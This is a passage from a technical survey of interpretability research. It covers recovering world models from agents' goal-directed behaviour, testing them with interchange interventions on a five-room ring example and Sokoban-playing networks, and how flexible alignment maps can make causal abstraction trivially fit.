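With P = 0.5 and 25 attempts, this gives about 0.18 when δ = 0, compared with 0.10 for an agent that doesn't randomize. When δ = 0.4, it gives about 0.28.

The same bound holds when the agent can't fully observe the state, even if every state looks the same to it. The goals require knowledge only on the first turn, when the robot must judge which number of successes is more likely. After that, it can move at random. With no deadline, it will eventually reach the jammed machine and attempt a repair as many times as necessary, whether or not it notices.

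The result depends on defining the goals in terms of the true states. If the goals are defined only by what the agent observes, and every state looks the same, an optimal agent doesn't need to know any transition probabilities. The result might also fail if the agent is penalized for slowness, because random movement would no longer be optimal.

The paper also shows that the kind of goal used in the simulation, a choice between one run of successes and one run of failures, is enough for agents that don't randomize. The error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than the 1/√n of the original bound.

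Nayebi treats partial observability differently, by asking what the agent can predict about its future observations. One kind of test is an even bet on whether a certain observation will follow a certain series of actions. A perfect agent makes the same bet whether the probability is 0.6 or 0.9, so even bets don't reveal the exact probability. If the agent instead chooses between betting on the observation and entering a lottery with known odds, its choices at different odds narrow the probability to a range. With 10 evenly spaced lotteries and perfect choices, the root-mean-square error is at most 0.05. This method recovers the agent's predictions about its observations, but generally not the transition probabilities between hidden states.

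### Changing the environment instead of the goal

An earlier theorem in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) concerns an agent whose utility function stays fixed while its environment changes. The agent knows what has changed. The changes are interventions on the environment's variables, such as fixing a variable's value or shifting it by a constant, and random mixtures of these. If the agent chooses optimally after every such change, its choices determine the causal relations and probabilities among all the variables that affect its utility. If its choices fall slightly short of optimal, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to the shortfall, and weak causal relations may be impossible to detect.

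This method also involves finding the point at which a decision changes. Suppose a doctor should treat a patient only if the chance of illness is above 50%. An experimenter makes a random fraction of patients ill and leaves the rest alone. If the doctor starts treating everyone when that fraction reaches 37.5%, the natural rate of illness must be 20%, because 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.5.

The two theorems apply to different agents. The 2024 theorem covers decisions that don't affect the environment variables on which utility depends, such as classifying an image. It therefore excludes the robot, whose actions change the state it faces next, although Richens and Everitt expect it can be extended to such cases. The theorem also has exceptions, such as a variable that changes the spread of utility but not its average, though these require finely tuned probabilities.

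The 2024 theorem recovers more causal information than the 2025 theorem. Suppose each state of the environment has a temperature and a pressure, and one affects the other within the same time step. Transition probabilities alone usually don't determine which is the cause. An agent can achieve every goal in the 2025 theorem without knowing which it is, because it can plan with the transition probabilities. It would need to know to adapt to an intervention that held the pressure fixed. Adapting to changes in the environment therefore requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment, and a world model recovered only from how an agent pursues goals may leave out causal relations that the agent knows.

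## Turning a recovered world model into a hypothesis about internals

A recovered world model gives the probability that each action, taken in a given state, leads to each possible next state. It contains no steps that turn an observation and a goal into an action, so interchange interventions can't test it yet. A researcher has to add those steps, and several different sets of steps are consistent with the agent's behavior.

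Five rooms, A to E, form a ring. Moving right leads from A to B, C, D, E and back to A, and moving left leads the other way round. The agent starts in A, its goal is to reach one of the other rooms, and a signal tells it whether the door between A and B is open. All the other doors stay open. The agent takes the shortest available route, so its first move depends on the goal and the signal:

| Goal | Steps going right | Steps going left | First move, door open | First move, door shut |
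|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 4 | right | left |
| C | 2 | 3 | right | left |
| D | 3 | 2 | left | left |
| E | 4 | 1 | left | left |

Suppose an observer has already recovered the agent's world model, using longer goals than these. With five rooms, two door states and two moves, the transition table has 20 rows. Two of the rows cover moving right from A, which leads to B if the door is open and leaves the agent in A if it is shut. No row includes a goal, so the researcher must add a planner, a procedure that uses the table to choose a move for a given goal and observation. The researcher then aligns the planner's intermediate variables, the quantities it computes along the way, with parts of the network.

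Interchange interventions can test an intermediate variable only if its value differs between runs. The door state varies between runs, but the layout of the ring never changes. Copying the network's representation of the layout from one run to another would therefore have no effect, even if the network relied on it. The same problem arises if the maintenance robot uses an estimate of 0.3 for every repair, because no source run can supply a different number. A researcher would need runs in which the estimate ought to differ, for instance because the robot can see how worn each machine is.

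### Different planners, same policy

At least three planners could sit on top of the ring's transition table:

- The door model has one intermediate variable, which records whether the door is open. It then finds the shortest available route to the goal.
- The route-length model computes the number of steps to the goal going right, which is infinite if the door is shut. It separately computes the number going left, and moves right only if the rightward route is strictly shorter.
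- The backward model starts at the goal, marks the neighboring rooms as one step away, marks their neighbors as two steps away, and continues until it reaches A.

All three choose the same move for all eight combinations of goal and signal. The agent's behavior can't even settle every detail within one planner. The route-length model needs a rule for ties, so the researcher made it move left. Behavior can't test that rule, because the two route lengths in a ring of five rooms always add up to 5 and so are never equal.

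LIME, a method for explaining a network's answer to one input, has the same limitation. It fits a simple model, such as a small decision tree, to the network's answers on similar inputs. The fidelity score is the average distance between the two sets of answers, so it does not depend on the tree's internal structure. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues show that the score is based on treating both the tree and the network as a chain of two variables, with the input connected directly to the output.

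A world model with a planner attached has the same problem as the tree. It may reproduce every move the agent makes, but so does a list of eight answers with no door, routes or distances in it. The theorems that derive a model from successful behavior don't show that the agent implements that model internally because, as Geiger, Harding and Icard point out, they don't restrict how the model maps onto the agent's parts.

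As Levine points out in *Math for AI Safety* (2026), if the goal is also unknown, the same behavior fits many pairs of model and goal. For example, when the door is shut, an agent in the ring goes left to reach B. It might treat the door as impassable, or as something it could open but would rather not.

Evidence for any particular set of intermediate variables therefore has to come from swaps.

### Scoring the door variable

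The eight inputs form 64 ordered pairs of a base and a source. When a researcher swaps the door variable, the door model predicts the correct move for the base's goal and the source's door state. That move differs from the base's own move only if the base's goal is B or C and the two door states differ, which happens in 16 pairs. Swapping a part of the network that has no effect on the output leaves the base's move unchanged, so it matches the prediction in the other 48 pairs and gives an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 75%.

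A part that stores only the chosen move also scores 75%. Swapping it makes the network output the source's move. In the 32 pairs where the source's door is shut, that move is "left", as the door model predicts. In the other 32, the source's move is "right" if the source's goal is B or C, while the door model predicts "right" if the base's goal is B or C. The two agree in 16 of these pairs, so the total is 48 of 64.

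If we count only the 16 pairs with a predicted change, we can rule out the part with no effect, because swapping it never produces the predicted move. But swapping the part that stores the move still produces the predicted move in 12 pairs. To rule out both parts, we need a pair for which the predicted move differs from the network's original move on each input. For example, the base can have goal B with the door shut, and the source can have goal E with the door open. The agent goes left in both runs, but after the swap, the door model combines goal B with an open door and predicts that the agent will go right.

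Only four of the 64 pairs have this property. The base must have goal B or C with the door shut, and the source must have goal D or E with the door open.

| What the swapped part carries | All 64 pairs | 16 pairs with a predicted change | 4 pairs where both runs go left and the prediction is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the output | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| The chosen move | 75% | 75% | 0% |
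| The number of steps going right | 87.5% | 81% | 25% |
| The door state | 100% | 100% | 100% |

An experimenter who draws 16 pairs at random has a 36% chance of missing all four of the most informative ones. Such pairs could be much rarer in a larger environment, so it is better to pick them out before the experiment starts.

A perfect score is easy to get at the input itself. Copying the signal from the source there just gives the network goal B with an open door, a case it already answers correctly. Even a network that looks up its eight answers in a table would pass all 64 swaps there. A perfect score deeper in the network is more informative. It shows that the network still carries the door state separately from the goal at that point, though not how it then finds a route.

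The number of steps going right is a better variable for testing the planner, because it depends on both the goal and the door, and no single part of the input contains it. Suppose the base has goal C and the source has goal E, both with the door open. The route-length model combines the source's 4 steps going right with the base's 3 steps going left and predicts a move left, while the door model predicts that the move will stay right, as in the base. No input to the network produces the combination of 4 and 3, so the policy has no move for it that could be copied.

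Of the 64 swaps of this variable, 24 create a combination that never occurs naturally, and in eight of these the two lengths are equal. Those eight swaps could therefore show how the network breaks ties, which can't be learned from its ordinary behavior.

### The circularity objection

Richens and colleagues object to using experiments of this kind to show that an agent has a world model. Interpretability researchers commonly change a representation inside an agent and check that its behavior changes as if the world had changed. Richens and colleagues argue that anyone who expects this result is assuming that the agent performs well under interventions. By the 2024 theorem, an agent that performs well under a wide enough range of interventions already has a causal world model, so the argument would risk assuming its conclusion.

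The objection holds against anyone who assumes the agent is consistent, but in an interchange experiment the researcher measures that consistency. Before running the swap with goal B as the base and goal E as the source, the researcher records the predicted move, "right". If the swapped part has no effect, or stores only the chosen move, the network goes left and the hypothesis fails. Hypotheses do fail such tests. None of the 384 swaps on the multimodal language model gave the predicted answer, and the search for a carried 1 in Llama-3.1 did little better.

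The swap also differs from the interventions in the 2024 theorem, in which the environment changes and the agent is informed. The swap leaves the real door shut, so if the network moves right, the agent walks into it. The researcher predicts this specific mistake, which would make sense if the door were open. The agent's competence in the real environment gives no reason to expect that mistake.

This reply works only if the researcher has chosen the planner, the part of the network and the pairs of inputs in advance. A swap may fail because the world model, the planner or the alignment is wrong. Someone who keeps replacing the planner until a swap succeeds is assuming that a world model exists, which is the mistake Richens and colleagues describe. With distributed alignment search (DAS), only results on held-out pairs can count as a test.

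Richens and colleagues have a related worry that supervised methods can leave it unclear whether the world model is in the agent, the probe or the two together. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) bases its definition of a world model on probing research, where researchers guard against this by using only simple functions to map from the activations, so that the map can't do much of the computation itself. They also use interventions to check that the representation affects the output.

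Another advantage of recovering a hypothesis from an agent's policy is that the transition probabilities come from the agent's choices, so nobody has adjusted them to fit the activations. The researcher invents the planner, however, and could adjust it to fit them.

### Interventions on trained agents

No published study appears to have recovered a world model from an agent's policy and then tested it against the same agent's activations. Lu and colleagues certify individual transitions, but only from behavior. The closest experiments use agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

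Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a recurrent network that had learned Sokoban by trial and error, without a built-in model of the game. They proposed two variables for each square of the board. One is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the other is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square. Either can take the value "never". They trained linear probes to read these variables from the 32 activations the network keeps for each square in each layer. These probes did far better than probes given only the board.

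To test whether the network uses these variables, the experimenters designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. At each square on the short route, they added the probe's vector for "never" to the network's activations. At the start of the long route, they added the vector for the direction that leads along it. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They used 200 levels with two routes for the agent and 200 with two routes for a box. As a control, they added vectors from untrained probes, scaled to a similar length.

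| Layer | Agent's route, trained probes | Agent's route, random probes | Box's route, trained probes | Box's route, random probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The trained vectors clearly did more than disturb the network. A baseline also needs several random vectors. For the agent's route, the success rates of the five random probes had standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points, so a baseline from only one could have been much too high or too low.

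Bush and colleagues carried out much of the full test. They stated their variables in advance, located them in the network, intervened, and compared the result with a specific prediction. Only a change from the agent's usual route counted as a success, so an intervention with no effect would have scored 0%. But they added vectors instead of copying activations from another run, and they had no high-level model to predict the result for every pair of inputs. Their percentages are therefore success rates for one kind of steering, not IIA.

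The variables also describe the agent's plan rather than the rules of its world. "I will push the box right from this square" describes a future choice. A transition model would contain the rule that pushing a box right moves it one square right.

Later work on a similar network came closer to finding such facts. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) had found a plan inside the network that predicts its actions about 50 steps ahead. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) then showed that researchers can read this plan without probes. The network keeps grids, called channels, with one number per square. In 59 of them, a high number on a square means that a box or the agent will move in a particular direction from there.

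When the experimenters erased what these 59 channels had carried over from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. To control for the difference in group size, they also did this to a random 37 of the 59, which lowered it by 41.3%.

They also tried to change the agent's next move by editing the channels, using 10,000 moves from ordinary play. Edits to the box channels succeeded 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for a probe. Edits to the agent channels succeeded only 53.2% of the time, because those channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box. Edits to the channels that pass the next move to the output succeeded most often, at 99.7%. As in the GPT-2 experiments, these edits work easily because the channels already hold the answer.

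The weights that connect these channels encode how each move changes a position. If the plan includes pushing a box right from one square, the weights extend the plan to the next square on the right, and negative values at walls stop it there. Taufeeque and colleagues describe this as part of a learned transition model. The transition model is the same in every run, so an interchange intervention can't test it. The experimenters instead multiplied the weights by 1.4, which enabled the agent, trained on 10 × 10 boards, to solve a 40 × 40 level. This is good evidence that the weights help to build long plans. A more specific test would alter the weights for one direction and check whether the agent makes the predicted mistakes in that direction only.

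Both groups found that the network builds its plan from both ends, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. A researcher who recovered a perfect transition table for Sokoban but assumed an ordinary forward search would have tested some of the wrong intermediate variables. The planning algorithm is a separate hypothesis from the transition table, and the network may have learned an unusual algorithm.

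*Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* (2025) looks for state transitions in a more practical agent, a model that controls robots, but doesn't complete the test. It reports that probes could read the transitions from the model's activations and did better than probes trained on its input embeddings, so the later layers seem to add relevant information. That comparison alone doesn't show whether the robot's actions depend on this information.

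The simulated agents that Richens and colleagues used would be a sensible place to try the full test. Each agent planned with an explicit model, so an experimenter could change one stored probability and check whether the recovered value and the agent's choices changed as predicted. The experimenter could then move on to trained networks, where nobody knows in advance where the model is.

### Choosing swaps that separate rival hypotheses

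When several hypotheses fit an agent's behavior, many swaps are uninformative because the hypotheses predict the same result. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, give a procedure for finding the useful ones:

1. Collect all the candidate models that fit the observed behavior.
2. Find the cheapest permitted intervention on which two remaining candidates disagree.
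3. Run it on the real system and discard every candidate that predicted the wrong result.
4. Repeat until no permitted intervention separates the remaining candidates.

If the real system matches one of the original candidates, every surviving model will correctly predict the result of every permitted intervention, including those nobody has run.

We can apply this to the ring. Suppose a researcher has four hypotheses about one part of the network, and treats all swaps as equally cheap. Two well-chosen swaps are enough to tell the hypotheses apart:

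| What the part carries | Base: goal B, door shut. Source: goal D, door open | Base: goal D, door shut. Source: goal B, door open |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the output | left | left |
| The chosen move | left | right |
| The door state | right | left |
| The number of steps going right | right | right |

For example, if the part carries the number of steps going right, the first swap combines 3 steps going right with 4 going left, and the second combines 1 with 2. The agent moves right both times. Each swap has only two possible results, so no single swap could always separate four hypotheses.

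Khanzadeh and colleagues tested the procedure on networks that read images of three handwritten digits. The first digit selects the left one of the other two if it is below 5, and the right one otherwise. The network must report whether the selected digit is at least 5. In the training images, the ink was close to red for high digits and close to green for low ones. Ordinary image networks trained on 60,000 of these images made no errors on new images of the same kind. But when the experimenters edited a single digit, the networks gave the wrong answer 26% of the time. They had learned to read the color, which more images of the same kind wouldn't have revealed.

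The experimenters then applied the procedure to find out what information each of 15 other networks used. They could recolor a digit, at a cost equal to the change in hue, or replace it with a digit of the other size, at a cost of 1. With no single intervention costing more than 0.5, the procedure needed an average of 13.6 interventions per image and cost 4.0 in total. Picking interventions at random cost 5.3 when choosing only among those that separated the candidates, and 33.9 when choosing among all permitted ones. Whenever the candidates included the true one, the final guarantee was correct.

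The guarantee depends on that condition. In three further networks, the first digit reached the output by a separate pathway. In every candidate model, a particular internal unit carried the digit, but changing that unit in the networks had no effect. Because the candidates all shared this error, testing for it would not have helped the procedure choose between them. When the experimenters allowed internal interventions with a cost of up to 1, 97% of runs ended with a false guarantee. Twenty random interventions afterwards exposed 69% of these errors. Choosing interventions at random from the beginning exposed the problem in 97% of runs, so the efficient method was much less likely to reveal that every candidate was wrong.

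These networks had one unit for each digit. In most trained agents, a researcher would first have to learn an alignment, for instance with DAS. The candidates would then include different alignments as well as different planners.

The two swaps in the ring can mislead a researcher in the same way. Suppose the part carries the agent's goal, which isn't among the four hypotheses. The door is shut in both bases, so the agent goes left both times, and the researcher concludes that the part has no effect. A few random swaps would probably correct this. For example, suppose the base has goal B, the source has goal D and the door is open in both. The agent would still move right if the part had no effect, but copying the goal makes it go left.

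## How flexible the alignment map may be

Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for a variable by rotating a layer's activations, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any invertible function as the alignment map. The more functions a researcher allows, the more high-level models fit the network. With no restriction, nearly every model that gives the right answers fits perfectly.

### A perfect score for the second circuit

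In the second circuit of Geiger, Harding and Icard, D1 compares the first two inputs, and the output copies D2, which already holds the final answer. This circuit scored only 50% as an implementation of the first circuit.

A change of variables raises the score to 100%. We keep D1 and replace D2 with a coordinate E, which is 1 if D1 and D2 are equal and 0 if they differ. The change is invertible, since D2 is 1 exactly when D1 and E are equal. On every input, E has the same value as B2, the first circuit's variable for the second pair. For example, if D1 is 1 and D2 is 0, the first pair matches and the two pairs have different relations, so the members of the second pair must differ.

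To swap B1 in the new coordinates, we copy D1 from the source, keep the base's E, and work out D2 from the two:

| Run | D1 | D2 | E | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (1, 1, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | different |
| Source (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | different |
| Base after swapping D1 and keeping D2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | different |
| Base after swapping D1 and keeping E | 0 | 1 | 0 | same |

The first circuit predicts "same" for this swap, and the new coordinates give the predicted answer for all 256 pairs of inputs. But computing D2 from D1 and E requires comparing the relations of the two pairs, which is the last step of the first circuit. The second circuit never compares D1 with anything, so the alignment map now performs that step.

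A rotation can't produce this result. Suppose D1 and D2 are activations, and the circuit answers "same" when D2 is above a threshold between 0 and 1. Take one input with D1 = 1 and D2 = 1, and another with D1 = 0 and D2 = 1. The circuit answers "same" to both, but the hypothesis predicts that a swap between them gives "different" whichever is the base, so both swaps must lower D2. Under a rotation the swap is linear, and exchanging the base and the source reverses the change to each activation, so if one swap lowers D2, the other raises it.

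### The theorem

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that flexible maps can do this for almost any network. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

- It is possible to number all the inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, as with all finite texts or all images of a given size.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- From every layer, some activation vector leads to each possible answer.
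- The network is large enough for the high-level model. Each variable can have a neuron of its own, in an order that matches the order of the computation, with at least one neuron left over in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, any high-level model that solves the same task has some invertible alignment map that gives an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%, even for joint swaps of several variables.

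The assumptions are not very demanding. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, a transformer with random weights almost certainly satisfies the second. The third can fail when a model has a large vocabulary and a narrow final layer, but in practice language models seem able to produce every word.

The proof builds the alignment map as a kind of lookup table. The map gives a code number to every activation vector that occurs in a layer and writes that number into every new coordinate. If the base's vector has code 17 and the source's has code 42, the vectors become (17, 17, …) and (42, 42, …). Since no two inputs share a vector, any one coordinate identifies the input, and therefore the value of every high-level variable for that input.

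Copying the first coordinate from the source gives (42, 17, …), a combination that no ordinary run produces, so the map can assign any unused activation vector to it. The two codes identify the source and the base, which determine the high-level model's predicted answer. By the third assumption, some activation vector leads to that answer, and slightly different vectors usually do too, so there are always unused ones to choose from. The map assigns one of these to the combination. Repeating this for every combination, layer by layer, completes the map.

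Block's conversation machine stored a sensible reply to every possible conversation. Similarly, the alignment map in the proof stores a vector for every possible swap, and that vector leads to the predicted answer. The network only has to keep its inputs distinct and be able to give each answer.

For the agent in the ring of five rooms, such a table would need only 64 entries for each variable. If its network meets the assumptions, the door model, the route-length model and the backward model can all score 100%. Even the rule for ties, which only swaps could test, would be impossible to determine, because one alignment map would make the network go left when the two routes are equally long and another would make it go right.

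### What flexible maps do in practice

Sutter and colleagues repeated the 2023 DAS experiments on the four-input matching task with three kinds of alignment map: one using individual neurons, a rotation, and a reversible neural network. They learned the rotations and reversible networks from 1,280,000 swaps and scored them on 10,000 new ones.

Maps to individual neurons generally scored lowest. With rotations, the scores for the pairs' relations fell sharply in the third layer, while with the reversible network as the map, they stayed close to 100% in all three layers. In the 2023 experiments, falling scores had suggested where the tested network combines the two relations, and the more flexible map removes that evidence. It also reached over 80% on networks with random weights, which had not learned the task.

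The results for language models were more extreme. The task, also used in the GPT-2 experiments, was to complete a sentence with the name that isn't repeated. The high-level model has one variable, which records which of the two names is repeated. Sutter and colleagues tested whether Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters implement it. With reversible networks as alignment maps, IIA was perfect for models of every size when their weights were random. These maps also aligned the high-level model with the fully trained 31M and 70M models, which never learn the task, although less accurately than before training.

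The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it doesn't cover these cases, but its proof helps explain them. The proof requires that assumption only for runs without a swap. When the base and source inputs differ, the map determines the answer, whether or not the network could produce it without the map.

These maps did not just memorize their training data, since they also succeeded on swaps outside it. A random network scrambles its input but keeps most of the information in it. A flexible map can therefore probably compute which name is repeated and set the activations to values that produce the predicted answer.

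Still, the theorem shows only that a perfect map exists, not that a researcher could learn it from a limited number of swaps or that it would work for new kinds of input. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, the IIA on the new names was low.

The high-level model that stores only the first object's identity scored about 50% with every kind of map, including the reversible network. The matching network had kept the object's identity, because 1,280,000 random inputs all produced different activations. But some inputs with the same relations produced very similar activations. By the third layer, the closest pairs with different relations were about 45 times as far apart as the closest pairs with the same relations. A reversible network trained on 1,000 swaps fitted them with over 99% accuracy, but one trained on the full set couldn't get above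 55% even on its own training swaps, apparently because it was too small to learn the table that the theorem describes.

### Rocks that run programs

Geiger, Harding and Icard connect the theorem to an older dispute in philosophy. On a simple view, a physical object runs a program if we can map the object's states to the program's states so that they change in step. Hilary Putnam and John Searle objected that this condition is far too easy to satisfy. A rock warming in the sun passes through a series of physical states. If we pair its first state with the program's first state, its second with the second, and so on, the rock counts as running the program on this view.

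The philosopher David Chalmers answered that the mapping must preserve the program's structure. Each component of the program's state must correspond to a separate part of the object, and those parts must affect one another as the components do, even in situations that never arise. The rock fails because its states are paired with the program's only for the one sequence it actually went through.

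Causal abstraction has much the same requirements, with separate groups of activations for separate variables and interventions to test how the variables affect each other. Geiger, Harding and Icard regard the theorem as an even stronger triviality argument because it shows that a network can meet these requirements for every algorithm that solves its task, as long as we may redescribe its activations however we like. The theorem is narrower than Putnam's argument in one way, since a network still can't implement an algorithm whose outputs differ from its own.

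They accept the result and hold that a network with a perfect alignment does implement the algorithm, however contrived the map. An experimenter can use the map to set each variable separately and predict what will happen, and a purely causal account of explanation requires little more. But they argue that some true claims of this kind explain little. We usually want to know what a system will do with untried inputs or after further training, and a good explanation should help us predict that.

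They give the example of a child who can tell whether two shapes and two faces stand in the same relation. If the child compares each pair and then compares the results, we would expect the child to succeed with arrows pointing up and down as well. The child only has to recognize whether the arrows match, and the rest of the procedure stays the same. A lookup table made from shapes and faces would have no entry for arrows, so we would have no reason to expect success.

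### Predicting answers to unfamiliar questions

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether variables found with rotations have this predictive value. They used DAS to locate variables in Llama-3-8B-Instruct on familiar kinds of prompt. They then changed the prompts in ways that shouldn't matter, such as giving prices in lira instead of dollars, and tried to predict which answers the model would get right.

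They copied the variable's value from each new prompt into several familiar prompts that the network answered correctly. If these swaps gave the outputs that the high-level model predicted, the network had probably computed the variable in its usual way, so they predicted that its answer to the new prompt would be right. They compared this method with the network's confidence and with a probe trained to recognize correct answers from the last token's activations.

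The table shows how often each method ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Task | Change to the prompts | Swaps | Confidence (best version) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a price is in a range | Lira instead of dollars | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Which name completes a sentence | Names from another language | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
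| Recalling facts | Different examples in the prompt | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Multiple-choice exam questions | An added distraction | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.69 |

Swaps gave the best predictions for 8 of the 10 changes that Huang and colleagues tried. On familiar prompts about prices, the probe scored higher than the swaps (0.96 against 0.91), but its advantage disappeared when the currency changed. This suggests that the probe relied on features that merely accompany correct answers in dollars.

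This supports the view that an alignment can do more than redescribe known behavior. However, the experiment used only rotations, so it didn't test whether more flexible maps would predict worse. The low scores on new names in the Pythia experiment suggest that they would.

A high IIA didn't guarantee good predictions either. Predictions generally improved as IIA rose, but this relationship broke down as IIA approached 100%. Some variables in early layers strongly affected the output but were poor predictors of whether an answer would be right. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these variables easily even when it makes a mistake later. When two candidate locations have similar IIAs, they recommend choosing the one that better predicts the model's behavior.

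### Ways to restrict the map

The simplest restriction is to require a linear map, which rules out the trick that gave the second circuit a perfect score. The Pythia experiments also offer some support for this restriction. When the map was an eight-layer reversible network, it scored nearly 100% throughout the 410M model's training, although the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000. A rotation, which is linear, came close to 100% only once training had finished, and its score followed the model's own accuracy much more closely. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't turn the intuition into a formal argument.

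Geiger, Harding and Icard add that later layers can easily use information that a linear function can extract. They know of no causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. But small recurrent networks that learn to repeat sequences do have such representations. These networks store each symbol as a direction and its position as a magnitude. When a symbol occurs twice, both occurrences lie along the same line, so no rotation can separate them. A researcher who allowed only rotations would wrongly conclude that the network doesn't store the two occurrences separately.

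Linear maps can also be too flexible. Choosing one direction in a space of 4,096 activations means fitting 4,095 numbers, and choosing a 300-dimensional subspace, about the size of those in Alpaca, means fitting over a million. In the Pythia experiments, rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which Sutter and colleagues take as a sign that the rotation may have learned part of the task.

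A researcher can measure how much the map contributes by repeating the whole search on an untrained network of the same design. This is a stricter comparison than the random rotations in the Alpaca experiments, which kept the trained network and left the map untrained. If the search also succeeds on the untrained network, success on the trained one is poor evidence of what the network learned. However, a trained network can score below its untrained version, as the smallest Pythia models did, perhaps because training made the relevant information harder to extract.

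Control tasks test the map's capacity more directly. The researcher keeps the inputs, replaces the predicted answers with arbitrary ones and trains a new map. If this map also succeeds, the method can fit almost anything. Researchers introduced control tasks to address the same problem in probes.

Another option is to penalize complicated maps, for instance by how much information it takes to describe them. Sutter and colleagues point out that research on probes never settled how to trade accuracy against complexity. Reporting the score at several levels of complexity avoids having to choose a tradeoff. In the 410M model, a perfect score required an eight-layer map early in training, but later only one or two layers. The eight-layer score alone would not have shown that training made the variable easier to find.

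Testing on new kinds of input is the most useful of these checks, because a lookup table of the training swaps has no entries for them. In the ring, a researcher could learn a map for the door variable without any runs in which the goal is room E, then test it using runs with goal E as sources. The map should pass if the network represents the door in the same way for every goal. A failure would be harder to interpret, since the network might represent the door differently when the goal is E. The new inputs should therefore be ones the network handles well. An untrained network is still a useful comparison, because the map itself may have learned a rule that works for every goal.

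### When several algorithms fit

Even with suitable restrictions, more than one algorithm may fit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to list every candidate explanation on simple logical functions. They found that several algorithms could align with the same network, and that one algorithm could align with several subspaces.

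Some of this variety is harmless, as with the two compatible models of the matching task. The problem is serious when the algorithms imply different network behavior in an untested situation, as two rules for breaking ties would.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, conclude that fitting an algorithm is necessary but not sufficient for showing that a network implements it. They study the narrower question of whether two networks work alike, which doesn't require naming the algorithm. Their method makes variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect its behavior on the task. It then checks whether a network's internal representations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network. If they don't, the two networks probably work alike.

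To test the method, they built transformers that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of their procedures sort the list and two count its entries. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity was 0.43 among the sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting procedures. The method distinguished algorithms that give nearly identical answers. But it measures similarity with linear maps, so it depends on the same assumption about representations as ordinary DAS.

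*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) considers a representation already divided into blocks, one for each high-level variable. It proves that changing the coordinates within each block, and then reordering the coordinates, preserves every constructive abstraction based on those blocks. Any other invertible change of coordinates breaks at least one such abstraction, though it may preserve others.

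Their example of an unsafe change closely resembles the one that rescued the second circuit. Two variables, X1 and X2, can each be 0 or 1. The new coordinates are Y1, which is 1 if X1 and X2 differ and 0 otherwise, and Y2, which equals X2. Setting X1 to 0 now means copying the current value of Y2 into Y1, rather than setting a coordinate to a fixed value. Reading X1 also requires both new coordinates, so X1 has no block of its own.

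The result doesn't determine which blocks to start with. The second circuit can be divided into D1 and D2 or into D1 and E, but only the division into D1 and E supports the first circuit's procedure.

*Position* (2026) argues that researchers should state the assumptions that let them single out one causal explanation, test at least one of these assumptions, and say how their conclusions would change if it were false. The paper criticizes the common habit of reporting a score, such as the accuracy of an alignment search, instead of those assumptions. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) also treats explanations as underdetermined and includes a pilot study on matching the wording of claims to the strength of their evidence.

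In the ring example, a careful claim might be that a single direction in one layer carries the door state. The researcher would also report that the map was linear, that the search excluded goal E, and the same search's score on an untrained network. If the network turned out to represent the door state non-linearly, a high score on goal E would still show that the direction controls the agent's moves in the cases tested, but the direction might be only part of how the network stores the door state.

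## Successful swaps that create unnatural internal states

Even when the alignment map is an ordinary rotation, a swap can succeed by putting the network into a state that no input produces. Later layers may then respond in a way they never do in normal operation. Such a swap shows that a direction can control the output, but not that the network normally uses that direction.

### An idle direction that a swap switches on

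Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can happen with just two activations. Suppose the network of the agent in the ring of rooms contains this pair:

- The first activation is 1 when the door is open and −1 when it is shut, but no later layer reads it.
- The second is 0 on every input. If it were positive, the agent would act as if the door were open, and if it were negative, as if the door were shut.

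The network carries the door state to its output by another route, so neither activation affects the output in normal operation. Swapping the first has no effect because no later computation uses it, nor does swapping the second, which is 0 in both runs.

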